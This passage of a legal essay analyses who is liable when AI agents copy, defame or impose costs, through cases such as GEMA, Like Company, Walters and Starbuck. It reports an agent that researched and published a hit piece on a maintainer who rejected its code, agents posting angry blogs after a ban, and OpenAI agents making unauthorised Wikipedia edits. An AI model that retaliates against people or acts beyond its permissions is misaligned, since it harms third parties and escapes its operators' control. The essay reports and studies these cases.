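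The Munich court held OpenAI liable for ChatGPT's answers because the company controlled the process that produced them. The court accepted that control could pass to a user who "provoked" an output, but GEMA's simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", had not done this. On Perplexity's reasoning, the person who typed that request would have made the copy, since they named the song and asked for its words. The court instead focused on the source of the lyrics, which was OpenAI's model, since the user had supplied only a title.

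In Meese's account, the judgment doesn't define provocation in general terms. An obvious example would be a user who gets around a refusal with a series of misleading prompts. Another might be a user who pastes in the lyrics and asks for them back, although the generator would then add nothing to them.

When Meese wrote, the judgment was not final and an appeal was very likely. GEMA also had a case pending before the same judges against Suno, a music generator, over compositions. GEMA has said it wants licence fees for training, for outputs and for what users do with the outputs, such as publishing them. If it succeeds on all three, it could have a claim over the same song at each stage of an agent's job.

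### *Like Company v. Google*: retrieval and the answer

The Munich case concerned lyrics that a model had memorised. An agent more often fetches the text, as in the restaurant example. *Like Company v. Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the CJEU, concerns fetched text. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates general are independent advisers who give their opinions before the judges deliberate, and those opinions are not binding.

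Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Like Company runs a free, advertising-funded Hungarian news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium there. Someone later asked Google's chatbot for a summary in Hungarian, naming the site and the subject. The answer described a pool 25 metres long and criticism from the public, neither of which was in the article. Rijo says the user was unknown. However, Bonadio (2026), in the Google-funded study *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, says that Like Company typed the prompt itself as a test.

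Like Company relies on a separate EU right for press publishers rather than claiming copyright in the article. The right covers "the online use of their press publications by information society service providers", but not private or non-commercial use by individuals. A newspaper can therefore use it against a chatbot's operator but not against someone who puts the summary on a personal blog, though that person may still face an ordinary copyright claim from the writer.

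The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether showing a publisher's text in answer to a user's prompt is an act of reproduction by the chatbot's provider. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the disputed answer as "partially identical" to the publisher's content. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) records the publishers' worries that chatbots take articles without permission or payment, and that the resulting summaries may replace the articles and reduce publishers' revenue.

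The opinion's main conclusions appear in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release. The use of an article can infringe the reproduction right in two ways:

- The chatbot reaches the article unlawfully, in particular by getting around an effective technical measure such as a paywall.
- The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

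A chatbot's answer that only reports the facts in an article does not infringe copyright, provided the chatbot accessed the article lawfully. Rijo notes that paraphrasing does not by itself rule out infringement.

A provider can also infringe the separate right to make an article available to the public. This generally happens when the article's form of expression appears recognisably and systematically in answers to relevant questions. One close paraphrase for one user might therefore reproduce the article without making it available to the public. This difference could matter to an agent provider whose users each ask for something different.

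Szpunar then considers who carries out these acts. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the provider is responsible if the use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter that use credibly and effectively. The wording closely resembles the test from *YouTube and Cyando*, the court's 2021 judgment on when a video platform is responsible for its users' uploads. Szpunar thus applies a similar test to a chatbot's own answers, which looks generous to providers because no user uploads those answers.

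Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that the opinion does not specify which measures would be appropriate, and suggests instructions that discourage quotation, limits on the length of copied passages, and a comparison of the answer with the original. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, quotes Szpunar's provisional view that Google seems to have appropriate measures in place. Szpunar also thought that the dolphin summary probably didn't infringe.

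Google argued that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to their use by chatbots. Szpunar disagreed, partly because Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results. Schrepel thinks this undermines another part of the opinion, where Szpunar says that the power to block and to sue leaves publishers in a strong bargaining position. A publisher that blocks Google may lose many readers, while Google can base its answers on another newspaper. The criticism seems right for Google, but it applies less to an agent provider with no search engine, which a publisher can block with little loss.

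The CJEU may answer more narrowly. Before the opinion, *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) called the publisher's complaint plausible but the Hungarian court's reference problematic, and urged the judges to be cautious.

### Where US and European reasoning part

If a chatbot often repeats newspaper articles nearly word for word, and its provider knows this and does nothing, the outcome in the United States depends largely on who made the copies. If users made them, the provider's inaction is not contributory infringement after *Cox*. Under Szpunar's test, the same inaction could make the provider responsible, even though users asked for the answers.

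Suppose the provider has installed a good filter but one close copy gets through. If a US court treats the provider as the copier, the filter is no defence to direct infringement, although it may reduce the damages. Szpunar would probably not hold this provider responsible unless copying was inherent in its business. American law therefore gives providers more protection than Szpunar's approach from liability for what their users do, but less for their own accidents.

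The Munich ruling falls between the two. Like a US court, the Munich court asked whose act produced the copy, but it treated control of the system as more important than the user's request. It attributed the outputs to OpenAI without asking whether OpenAI had been careless. If the CJEU adopts Szpunar's test, a German court may have to give more weight to a provider's precautions, at least under the press publishers' right.

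### When the agent writes the prompt

In all of these disputes, a person typed the request that produced the text or recording. In the restaurant example, the person instructs the agent, which writes a separate prompt for the generator. The agent is then in the position of the customer who pressed the button in *Cablevision*, which gives the generator a fairly good defence, especially when the prompt includes the article. It is still unclear whether the agent acted for the user or for its own provider, and the answer probably depends on how much the user's instruction specified.

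If the user pastes the link and tells the agent to "copy this article" to the blog, the user has chosen both the work and the act. A US court would therefore probably treat the user as the direct infringer and the agent as a more complex version of a record button. After *Cox*, the agent provider would rarely be contributorily liable. If the agent uses the generator to reformat the text, the generator has only returned the text it received.

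European law is less likely to hold only the user responsible. The prompt in *GEMA* was also a plain request for a copy, and OpenAI was still held responsible for the result. The agent provider can distinguish that case because the article came from the news site, not from its model. But its system retrieved the article, which brings it closer to Google's position in *Like Company*. A provider whose agent republishes whole articles on request without any check would struggle to show that it had taken appropriate measures. The user could also be liable to the freelancer who wrote the article.

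A user who asks an agent to "summarise this article" has chosen the work and requested something that is usually lawful. If the summary infringes, it is because the software stayed too close to the original. *Cablevision* can still be used to argue that the user is liable, because the user's instruction led to the summary and innocence is no defence. But no person selected the sentences in the summary, while Cablevision's customers got exactly the programme they selected.

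The agent's prompt could become the most important evidence. If the user typed only those three words and the agent told the generator to "keep the author's best lines", the agent provider's software added the instruction that made the summary infringe. A US court could compare this with the extra copies in the Polyvore case, which users had never requested, and hold the agent provider directly liable. If the agent asked for a short summary in fresh words and the generator copied anyway, the generator's operator looks more responsible. A log of the prompt would help tell these cases apart, but the rights holder will probably get it only after suing.

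Szpunar's test assumes that one provider both retrieves the article and writes the answer. Here two companies share the work and could take different precautions. The agent provider knows where the text came from, so it can respect paywalls, instruct the generator not to quote, and compare the summary with the article before posting it. The generator's operator may see only the text, without its source. It can check whether the output repeats the input, but it can't easily tell whether the customer owns the text. A court that applies the test sensibly would therefore expect more precautions from the agent provider.

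The instruction **"find something good and adapt it"** leaves nearly every choice to the agent. The user hasn't named an article and may never learn which one the agent used. They asked for an adaptation, but could reasonably have expected the agent to choose something it was free to adapt. Because the agent provider's system selects the work, Scalia's remark about video on demand suggests that the provider is the direct infringer in the United States. The provider would reply, as Perplexity can, that software made the selection automatically at a user's request.

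If a court accepted that reply and also found that the user had chosen too little to have caused the copy, it would probably turn to the generator, whose operator would say that it merely obeyed the agent's prompt. If the court accepted that too, there would be no direct infringer and therefore no secondary liability. Goodyear's fictitious legal person would in theory supply the missing infringer, but after *Cox* this would rarely make anyone pay. A court would more likely avoid this outcome by holding that a company that builds software to choose works for its users is responsible for the choices.

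The European approach depends less on finding a human choice. A commercial service for finding and rewriting other people's articles could well have infringement built into its business model. For a general-purpose agent, the court would consider the provider's precautions, such as making the agent search first for works in the public domain or under licences that allow adaptation, and ask the user before adapting anything else.

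## Who answers for what an agent publishes?

Suppose customers stay away from the restaurant in the running example because the agent's summary wrongly said that inspectors had closed the kitchen. The restaurant's owner will want the post removed and compensation for the lost bookings. The owner's claim is for defamation, and the possible defendants are the user, the agent provider and the company that hosts the blog. The outcome depends heavily on whether the user approved the text, asked for a post but didn't read it, or never asked for one.

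### Publication and fault

In US law, someone publishes a statement by communicating it, deliberately or carelessly, to at least one person other than its subject. A person who repeats a falsehood is generally as liable as the person who first said it, so the user gains little by pointing out that software wrote the words. Bookshops and others who merely distribute a text are usually liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was defamatory.

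The owner must also prove fault. For a private person, this usually means negligence, a lack of reasonable care over whether the statement was true. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. As Judge Adams explains in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a plaintiff suing a company must prove that the individuals responsible for the publication had this state of mind. Showing that the agent's software had the correct article in its input probably isn't enough.

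### Lawsuits over what chatbots write

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. The answer included an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Riehl realised within 90 minutes that it was false. In May 2025 a Georgia court gave OpenAI summary judgment on grounds that Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes as independent of one another:

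- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because he knew that ChatGPT invents things and had seen repeated warnings about it.
- Walters proved neither negligence nor actual malice. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.
- He had suffered no actual damage, as he conceded, and could not recover other kinds of damages.

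Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. According to the ABA Journal, Judge Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent simply because it knows it can make a mistake. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak for us to learn much from it, and worries that if disclaimers are enough to avoid liability, no such lawsuit can succeed.

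Warnings may not be enough when an agent posts to a blog. Riehl was using ChatGPT himself and had read the warnings, but the blog's readers see only a post under the user's name and have no reason to suspect that software invented part of it. The restaurant's owner may also be able to show damage from cancelled bookings, and could name a precaution that the provider failed to take, such as automatically comparing the summary with the article.

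Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it suffered that kind of damage. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company that they had cancelled after Google searches led them to believe it had settled a deceptive-sales lawsuit by the state's attorney general. No government had sued it. Wolf River sued Google in state court in March 2025, alleging that none of the sources Google linked to contained the claim. Google moved the case to federal court.

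Two other plaintiffs have survived motions to dismiss. Robert Starbuck, an activist, is suing over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including invented criminal convictions. Google's legal department had received letters from him before any of the 22 appeared. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams held that ignoring such letters could be evidence of actual malice, and that *Walters* did not help Google because the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence. But a claim in Delaware only has to be possible to survive at this stage, and Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory. In September, a federal judge in Illinois let James Keene proceed with part of his suit over AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the judge treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed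 fact.

The Munich Regional Court has gone further, though only in a preliminary ruling. AI Overviews had wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams, and UTS (2026) reports that the court held Google directly responsible and issued a temporary injunction. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* explains that the answers combined material from several sources in a way that none of the sources did, and that a similar answer appeared after the publishers sent Google a formal warning. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this because each overview was "a self-contained statement", according to Connor, who adds that Google planned to appeal. According to *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026), two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. German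 law allows an injunction against a false statement without proof of negligence, which makes it easier to get a post removed than to get compensation.

The complaints to Google mattered because its tools kept producing answers about the same people. An agent usually writes each post once, so nobody can warn its provider beforehand. For a single bad summary, the owner will probably have to show that the provider designed the product carelessly.

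### Is AI text "information provided by another"?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". It most clearly protects companies like the blog host. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally applied the protection even when a host received a complaint and left the post up.

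Section 230's protection is broad. In *Joan Doe v. Snap, Inc* (2025), the Delaware Superior Court dismissed claims against Snap, Verizon and Apple over material that reached a child through their services. Goldman, in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, quotes the court's reasoning that another defendant had created all the content, and notes that the court applied section 230 to every type of claim in the case. A host should have the same protection when a customer's agent writes the post, as long as the host had no part in writing it.

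The agent provider's position is much less certain. The Act defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The newspaper wrote that inspectors gave a warning, and the user asked for a summary. Neither said that the kitchen closed, so that claim came from the provider's software. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated text. Section 230 was not among Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit.

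Providers can argue that a language model only rearranges what other people have written, much as a search engine does when it shows extracts. Courts commonly ask whether the defendant contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The provider would have a respectable defence if the newspaper itself had wrongly reported a closure and the agent had repeated it accurately, because the falsehood would be the newspaper's. Its defence is poor if the falsehood first appeared in the summary.

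Section 230 also protects users. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted someone else's article online was immune. Our user could similarly argue that the agent provider created the false sentence and the user merely passed it on, though this would be a novel use of the law. The owner would reply that the user commissioned the text and so is partly responsible for creating it. That reply is strong if the user asked for something scandalous, but weaker if the user asked only for an accurate summary.

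### When the user approved the text

Suppose the agent shows the user a draft and the user presses "publish". Unless section 230 protects the user, the owner has a good case, because the user had read the article and should have noticed that nobody closed the kitchen.

The agent provider's position then looks like OpenAI's in *Walters*, because the provider gave a draft to one person who had seen the warnings and could check it. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by AEI, require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy". A person who starts a falsehood can still be liable for repetition they should have foreseen, and a company that sells a tool for writing blog posts should foresee that users will publish them. But the user's decision to publish after reading the draft makes it easier for the provider to shift the blame to the user.

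A current lawsuit tests whether that changes once the provider knows about a particular user. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes a woman's complaint against OpenAI, which alleges that a ChatGPT user generated defamatory, clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues. She says OpenAI chose not to intervene after she named the user, described what he was doing and asked it to act. Her claims include negligence and defective design. If they succeed, an agent provider could owe duties to a stranger even over texts that its user read and chose to send.

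### When the user asked for a post but did not see it

In the restaurant example, the user typed one instruction and may not have looked at the blog since. But they meant a post to appear under their own name, so it is hard to say they didn't publish it. Letting a text about a named business go online unread also looks negligent.

The result could be different if the summary were about a politician, who would have to prove actual malice, meaning that the user knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth, and failing to check is not enough on its own. A user who never read the post had no such doubts, so they may be safer from liability than one who read the draft, thought it looked wrong and posted it anyway. However, courts also treat deliberately avoiding the truth as recklessness.

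The agent provider is more exposed when its agent posts without showing the user the text than when the user approves a draft, because its software both wrote and published the words. The provider may tell users in its terms to check the output, but they can't check text they don't see before it is posted, and the restaurant's owner never agreed to those terms.

A business that blamed the AI agent writing its blog would probably fare no better than Air Canada did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's actual policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part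 of the website. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind any court, and negligent misrepresentation, which involves someone relying on wrong information, is a different wrong from defamation. The case also doesn't settle whether agency law supports the same answer for an ordinary user.

### When nobody asked for it: the attack on Scott Shambaugh

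Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to speed up some of matplotlib's code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code, so closing the proposal was routine.

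The agent then posted an article that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice, insecurity and wanting to protect a "little fiefdom". Another post under its name, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists the agent's steps: it searched Shambaugh's past contributions (under the heading "Research the target"), published the attack through the code-hosting site GitHub, and linked to it from the closed proposal. Shambaugh found from data on the agent's activity that the attack came 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous work.

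Shambaugh reports that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described a "social experiment" in scientific programming. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work, and when it reported other people's comments, usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. The instructions that set the agent's personality included "Don't stand down" and a warning not to be an asshole. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was behind the whole thing. These are one person's estimates, and the operator's account is unverified.

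Even if the operator's account is true, the operator partly asked for this post. They wanted regular posts about the agent's dealings with other people, stopped reviewing them, and ran software with instructions to push back. A court could well find that a hostile post about a real person was a foreseeable result. The operator also kept the agent running for six days after the attack. In US law, someone who knows of a defamatory statement on property they control, and unreasonably leaves it there, can be liable as if they had published it. An old California case applied this rule to a tavern that failed to remove graffiti from a lavatory wall.

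Shambaugh would still have some difficulty suing. Guesses about a person's motives are usually protected opinion, so a claim would have to focus on false statements of fact. Shambaugh says the post presented some invented details as truth. There was also no obvious company to sue. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines, and the operator switched between models from several suppliers so that no single supplier saw everything the agent did. GitHub, as the host, has a strong section 230 defence.

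The gap would be wider if an agent did something that its user could not have foreseen and its provider had taken reasonable care to prevent. Neither would be at fault, the host would be immune, and an American victim would probably recover nothing. Defamation law already leaves some victims of human mistakes without compensation, but agents could make that outcome more common.

### Submissions that volunteers didn't want

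Most unwanted output from agents takes up people's time without defaming anyone. MJ Rathbun attempted a task that matplotlib's maintainers had set aside for newcomers. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than it would have taken to make it, because the aim was to teach a new contributor. The maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth making.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, ended its payments for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. Volunteers had to investigate every report, and fewer than one in twenty had identified a real flaw in 2025. Many of the reports came from people pasting in AI text, so they are evidence of the work AI text creates for reviewers more than of agents acting alone. By contrast, 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote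 several angry blog posts after Wikipedia's editors banned it.

The law offers these projects little help, since submitting an unhelpful proposal is not in itself unlawful. They can ban the account or close the proposal, but by then someone has read it. Better models should reduce false reports, but correct submissions also take time to review, and a project may have good reasons to prefer a slower human contributor.

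### Hosts in Europe, and the Grok images

European hosts have more duties than American ones. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content that a customer stores with it if it doesn't know about the content, or if it acts quickly once it does. It must offer an easy way to report such content, and give the customer reasons if it removes a post. No host has a general duty to monitor everything it stores. A report counts as knowledge if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If the restaurant's owner writes only "this is false", the host can't tell who is right, but if the owner includes a copy of the inspectors' warning, the host would find it much harder to defend doing nothing.

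These rules assume that the host and the author are different people. Around January 2026, users of the social network X replied to photographs of real people, mostly women, asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok, the chatbot of xAI, which then owned X, generated the pictures and posted them publicly in the same conversations. On 9 January X limited this use of Grok to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing.

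The users who typed the requests are the easiest to blame, but many of them were anonymous. The Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for information that its users provide. X could argue that it only hosted what its users requested, but they provided text, and the company's own model made the pictures. Unlike an ordinary blog host, the company could also have blocked each picture before it was made.

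The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create, so the European Commission did not need to decide who made any particular image. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings into whether X had met this requirement for Grok. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had opened an investigation of X under the UK's Online Safety Act on 12 January, and California's attorney general demanded on 16 January that xAI stop producing such images. Opening an investigation is not a finding that the company broke the law. In the United States, the Take It Down Act now requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It would not help a restaurant remove a false story about its kitchen, because it covers only intimate images.

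### Approval, labels and traceable accounts

The simplest safeguard is to have the user approve each post. This would probably have caught the false closure, and it identifies a person who chose to publish. The objection is that people who use agents want to avoid this work, and after many harmless drafts they will press "publish" without reading. MJ Rathbun's operator declined chances to take part. A provider could reduce the problem by asking for approval only when a post makes a factual claim about a named person or business, though its software would sometimes miss such claims.

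Under article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a business that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Such a label does not prevent harm. MJ Rathbun openly identified itself as an AI in its attack, yet Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side. After *Walters*, a label might help the publisher, who could argue that no reasonable reader would believe a post marked as AI-generated. Courts should be wary of that argument where readers cannot easily check the post's claims.

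Shambaugh wants agents to be traceable to the people who run them, and platforms to be required to enforce this. That addresses the main problem in the matplotlib case, that nobody could find the operator. But a host can't reliably tell an agent's account from a person's, so it might have to identify everyone, including whistleblowers and others with good reasons for anonymity. People running free software on their own machines could also move to a host that doesn't ask who they are. A narrower rule would let accounts stay anonymous in public while the host keeps a verified contact and discloses it only under a court order. Small hosts would then have to store sensitive records, and a victim would still need to pay for a lawsuit to see them.

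## What does agent traffic cost, and who pays?

An agent that publishes a post uses servers that other people pay for, even if the post is accurate and original. Heavy traffic may also take up the site staff's time. In the restaurant example, the newspaper may lose a reader who would have seen its adverts, or it may count the agent as a reader and give advertisers misleading figures. These costs are tiny for one blog post, but they add up when thousands of people send agents or one agent keeps repeating its work.

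### Why some requests cost more than others

Every response uses bandwidth, the capacity to send data. Large sites save money by keeping copies of popular pages in a cache, a store close to the reader. If a page isn't in the cache, the site's own servers have to find or build it. In *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Wildani and Ahmad compare this to a local library borrowing a book from another library.

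Caches work well for people because people mostly read the same popular pages, while crawlers and agents often request pages that hardly anyone reads. Wildani and Ahmad modelled agents that search repeatedly to improve an answer, and found that typically 70% to 100% of what the agents fetched in each round was new. Such requests can also push popular pages out of the cache, which slows the site down for human readers. Wildani and Ahmad also examined one Cloudflare server, where AI crawlers clearly reduced the share of requests that the cache could answer, though they call the effect "relatively limited" so far.

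A generator can rarely reuse its output, because each prompt is different and the model has to run again on an expensive chip. Suppose a news page is 2 megabytes and the site pays 5 cents per gigabyte of bandwidth. Sending the page then costs about a hundredth of a cent. A picture that costs 4 cents to generate is 400 times as expensive. A database query usually costs something in between, since the server has to compute an answer but doesn't run a large model.

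### What Wikimedia has measured

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has published some of the most detailed figures. It doesn't sell bot controls, but it does sell high-volume access to its content, so it has some interest in moving companies to the paid service. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that the bandwidth used for downloading images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. Bots accounted for only about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, the requests that the caches couldn't serve and that went to the core data centres. If those two figures count comparable requests, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to reach those data centres.

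This background load also uses up spare capacity. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people used Wikimedia's site to watch a 90-minute video of a 1980 presidential debate. Network traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's connections to the internet were full for about an hour. Mueller and colleagues say that Wikimedia can normally handle such surges, but bots had left less capacity for this one.

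They attribute most of the growth to scrapers collecting training data, so their figures are little help in estimating what user-triggered fetches cost. Wikimedia's critics think it is partly responsible. One contributor pointed out in a comment on the article that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to request the files individually. Mueller replied that bots were also scraping content that Wikimedia did offer in bulk.

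The problem has continued. *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) called the load "unsustainable" and said that about 33% of requests to Wikimedia's programming interfaces came from unidentified clients. If Wikimedia can't identify these clients, it can't tell how many of their requests were for a waiting user. Staff time is a large part of the cost. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) says Wikimedia wants its reliability engineers to spend 50% less time fighting scrapers.

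In October 2026 Wikimedia published findings linking OpenAI's agents to millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from a free database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that this traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. Wikimedia's staff then had to work out who was responsible. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents also made unauthorised edits and tried to use a note-taking tool to fetch data from other sites.

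Wikimedia says only that the agents may have contributed to the outage. The query service may already have been fragile, since Datta's guide, published the same month, lists a plan to replace the service's software with something more robust. The reports also describe agents that OpenAI itself operated, so the incident is better evidence of how much load agents can create than of how much ChatGPT's users normally create.

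### Open-source hosts

Wildani and Ahmad list similar problems at several open-source projects, drawing on *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025). Crawlers made the code host SourceHut slow and unstable. At Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, they downloaded large files hundreds of times a day and significantly increased its bandwidth use. Fedora, which distributes a version of Linux, responded to slow service by blocking traffic from some entire countries. The blocks also shut out Fedora's users in those countries, who had nothing to do with the crawlers.

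The projects reported these effects themselves, and nearly all their reports describe bulk crawling. An agent that opens one manual page for a programmer is unlikely to do comparable harm, but one that downloads the whole manual each time someone asks a question could.

### How much traffic comes from users' requests?

Most of the broader figures come from companies that profit from concern about bots. Cloudflare, Fastly, Akamai, DataDome and HUMAN Security sell tools for detecting or controlling bots, and TollBit helps publishers charge them. In a press release, Akamai announced a partnership with TollBit so that Akamai's customers can "charge for premium access". The figures may still be accurate, but each company has data only on its own customers and chooses what to publish.

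Cloudflare says that user-triggered fetching, which it calls "user action" crawling, increased more than 15-fold in 2025. AI bots other than Google's main crawler still made only 4.2% of requests for web pages. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* cites TollBit data showing one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits at the end of 2025, up from one for every 200 at the start of the year. Between the second and fourth quarters, visits by training crawlers fell by about 15%, while visits by bots that retrieve pages to answer questions rose by about 33%.

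Cloudflare's later figures appear to show the opposite trend. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report that training made up 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. The two companies have different customers, and the categories are also unstable. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) found that Cloudflare's figure for the same June period changed from 52.3% to 45.94% and then to 51.19% as Cloudflare relabelled the data. More than a third of crawler activity comes from bots that serve several purposes, so relabelling cannot fully separate fetches for users from training.

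Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026) has one of the few measurements that bear on the cost of each fetch. It reports that 57% of requests by AI fetchers in January 2026 were for content that wasn't in the cache. Fastly suggests that people may be asking about very recent or changing matters, such as match scores. It counts OpenAI's search crawler as an AI fetcher, along with ChatGPT-User, so not every request had a user waiting. Bots that Fastly could verify made only 1% of all requests, and AI bots made 8% of those, so verified AI bots made fewer than one request in a thousand.

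These counts miss many agents. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, notes that browsers with built-in agents routinely get past traditional filters. HUMAN Security, which tries to detect them, found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, from almost nothing. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), a company representative puts agents at about 2% of the traffic observed. Growth hasn't been steady, since Akamai saw agent traffic decline in December 2025 even as overall AI bot traffic rose.

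The best-documented damage comes from bulk crawling, and nobody has published the data needed to estimate what user-triggered fetches cost a typical site. These fetches probably cost most sites little today, but they could be expensive for a site with many pages that are rarely read or constantly changing.

### Five drafts instead of one

The costs are easier to trace when an agent asks for generated content. Suppose that 10,000 users each need one picture. For simplicity, assume that the generator spends $0.04 on each picture and charges the same amount to customers who pay per picture. If each agent orders one picture, the total is $400. If each agent orders five drafts and keeps the best, the total is $2,000, so the extra drafts cost $1,600.

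| How the generator charges | Who pays the extra $1,600 at first | Who may pay later |
|---|---|---|
| Free tier | The generator's operator | Paying customers, or free users whose allowance shrinks |
| Flat subscription | The generator's operator | All subscribers, through higher prices or tighter limits |
| Metered, on the users' own keys | The users, at 16 cents each | The agent provider, if the users can recover the money |
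| Metered, on the agent provider's key | The agent provider | The agent provider's customers, through its own prices |

Whoever decides how many drafts to order has little reason to economise if someone else pays. An agent provider that uses its own API key will notice if its bill grows fivefold, and may change the software. If the agent uses the users' keys instead, the users pay for the rejected pictures while the provider still gets credit for the better results. A generator that makes a profit on each picture may welcome the extra orders.

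Extra drafts are not always waste. If a person working without an agent would have ordered three pictures before choosing one, the agent adds only two, at an extra cost of $800.

### Who owes the bill when an agent loops?

Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that every picture has failed and orders 25,000 pictures overnight on the user's key, running up a bill of $1,000. Terms for paid APIs commonly make account holders responsible for everything done with their keys, intended or not. The generator produced what was ordered, and its operator usually has no way to know that the agent was mistaken. The user therefore probably owes the money. The comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act support this conclusion with their general rule that whoever employs a tool is responsible for its results.

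The user has better arguments against paying in some situations. If the generator promised to stop at a spending cap and didn't, the user can dispute everything above the cap. (A budget alert is different because it only sends a message.) If the generator caused the repeated orders, for example by returning an error after each successful picture, it would have trouble justifying the charges. If its staff noticed the loop and deliberately let it run, the user could argue that the generator knowingly took advantage of a mistake.

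Paying by credit card probably doesn't protect the user much. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but that limit doesn't apply if the person who made the charge had actual or apparent authority. A user who put a card on the account and gave the agent a working key will find it hard to argue that the charges were unauthorised.

The user could then try to recover the $1,000 from the agent provider, arguing that competent software would stop after repeated failures. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the claim would usually depend on the contract. Provider terms commonly disclaim liability for such losses or cap it, sometimes at the fees the customer has paid, which could be very little for a $20 subscription. Consumer law may override some of these terms. The user may also discover the loss late, because many agents offer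 little or no usage monitoring.

If the agent used the provider's key, the provider owes the generator and can charge the user for it only if its terms with the user allow that.

### When is a cost imposed on someone?

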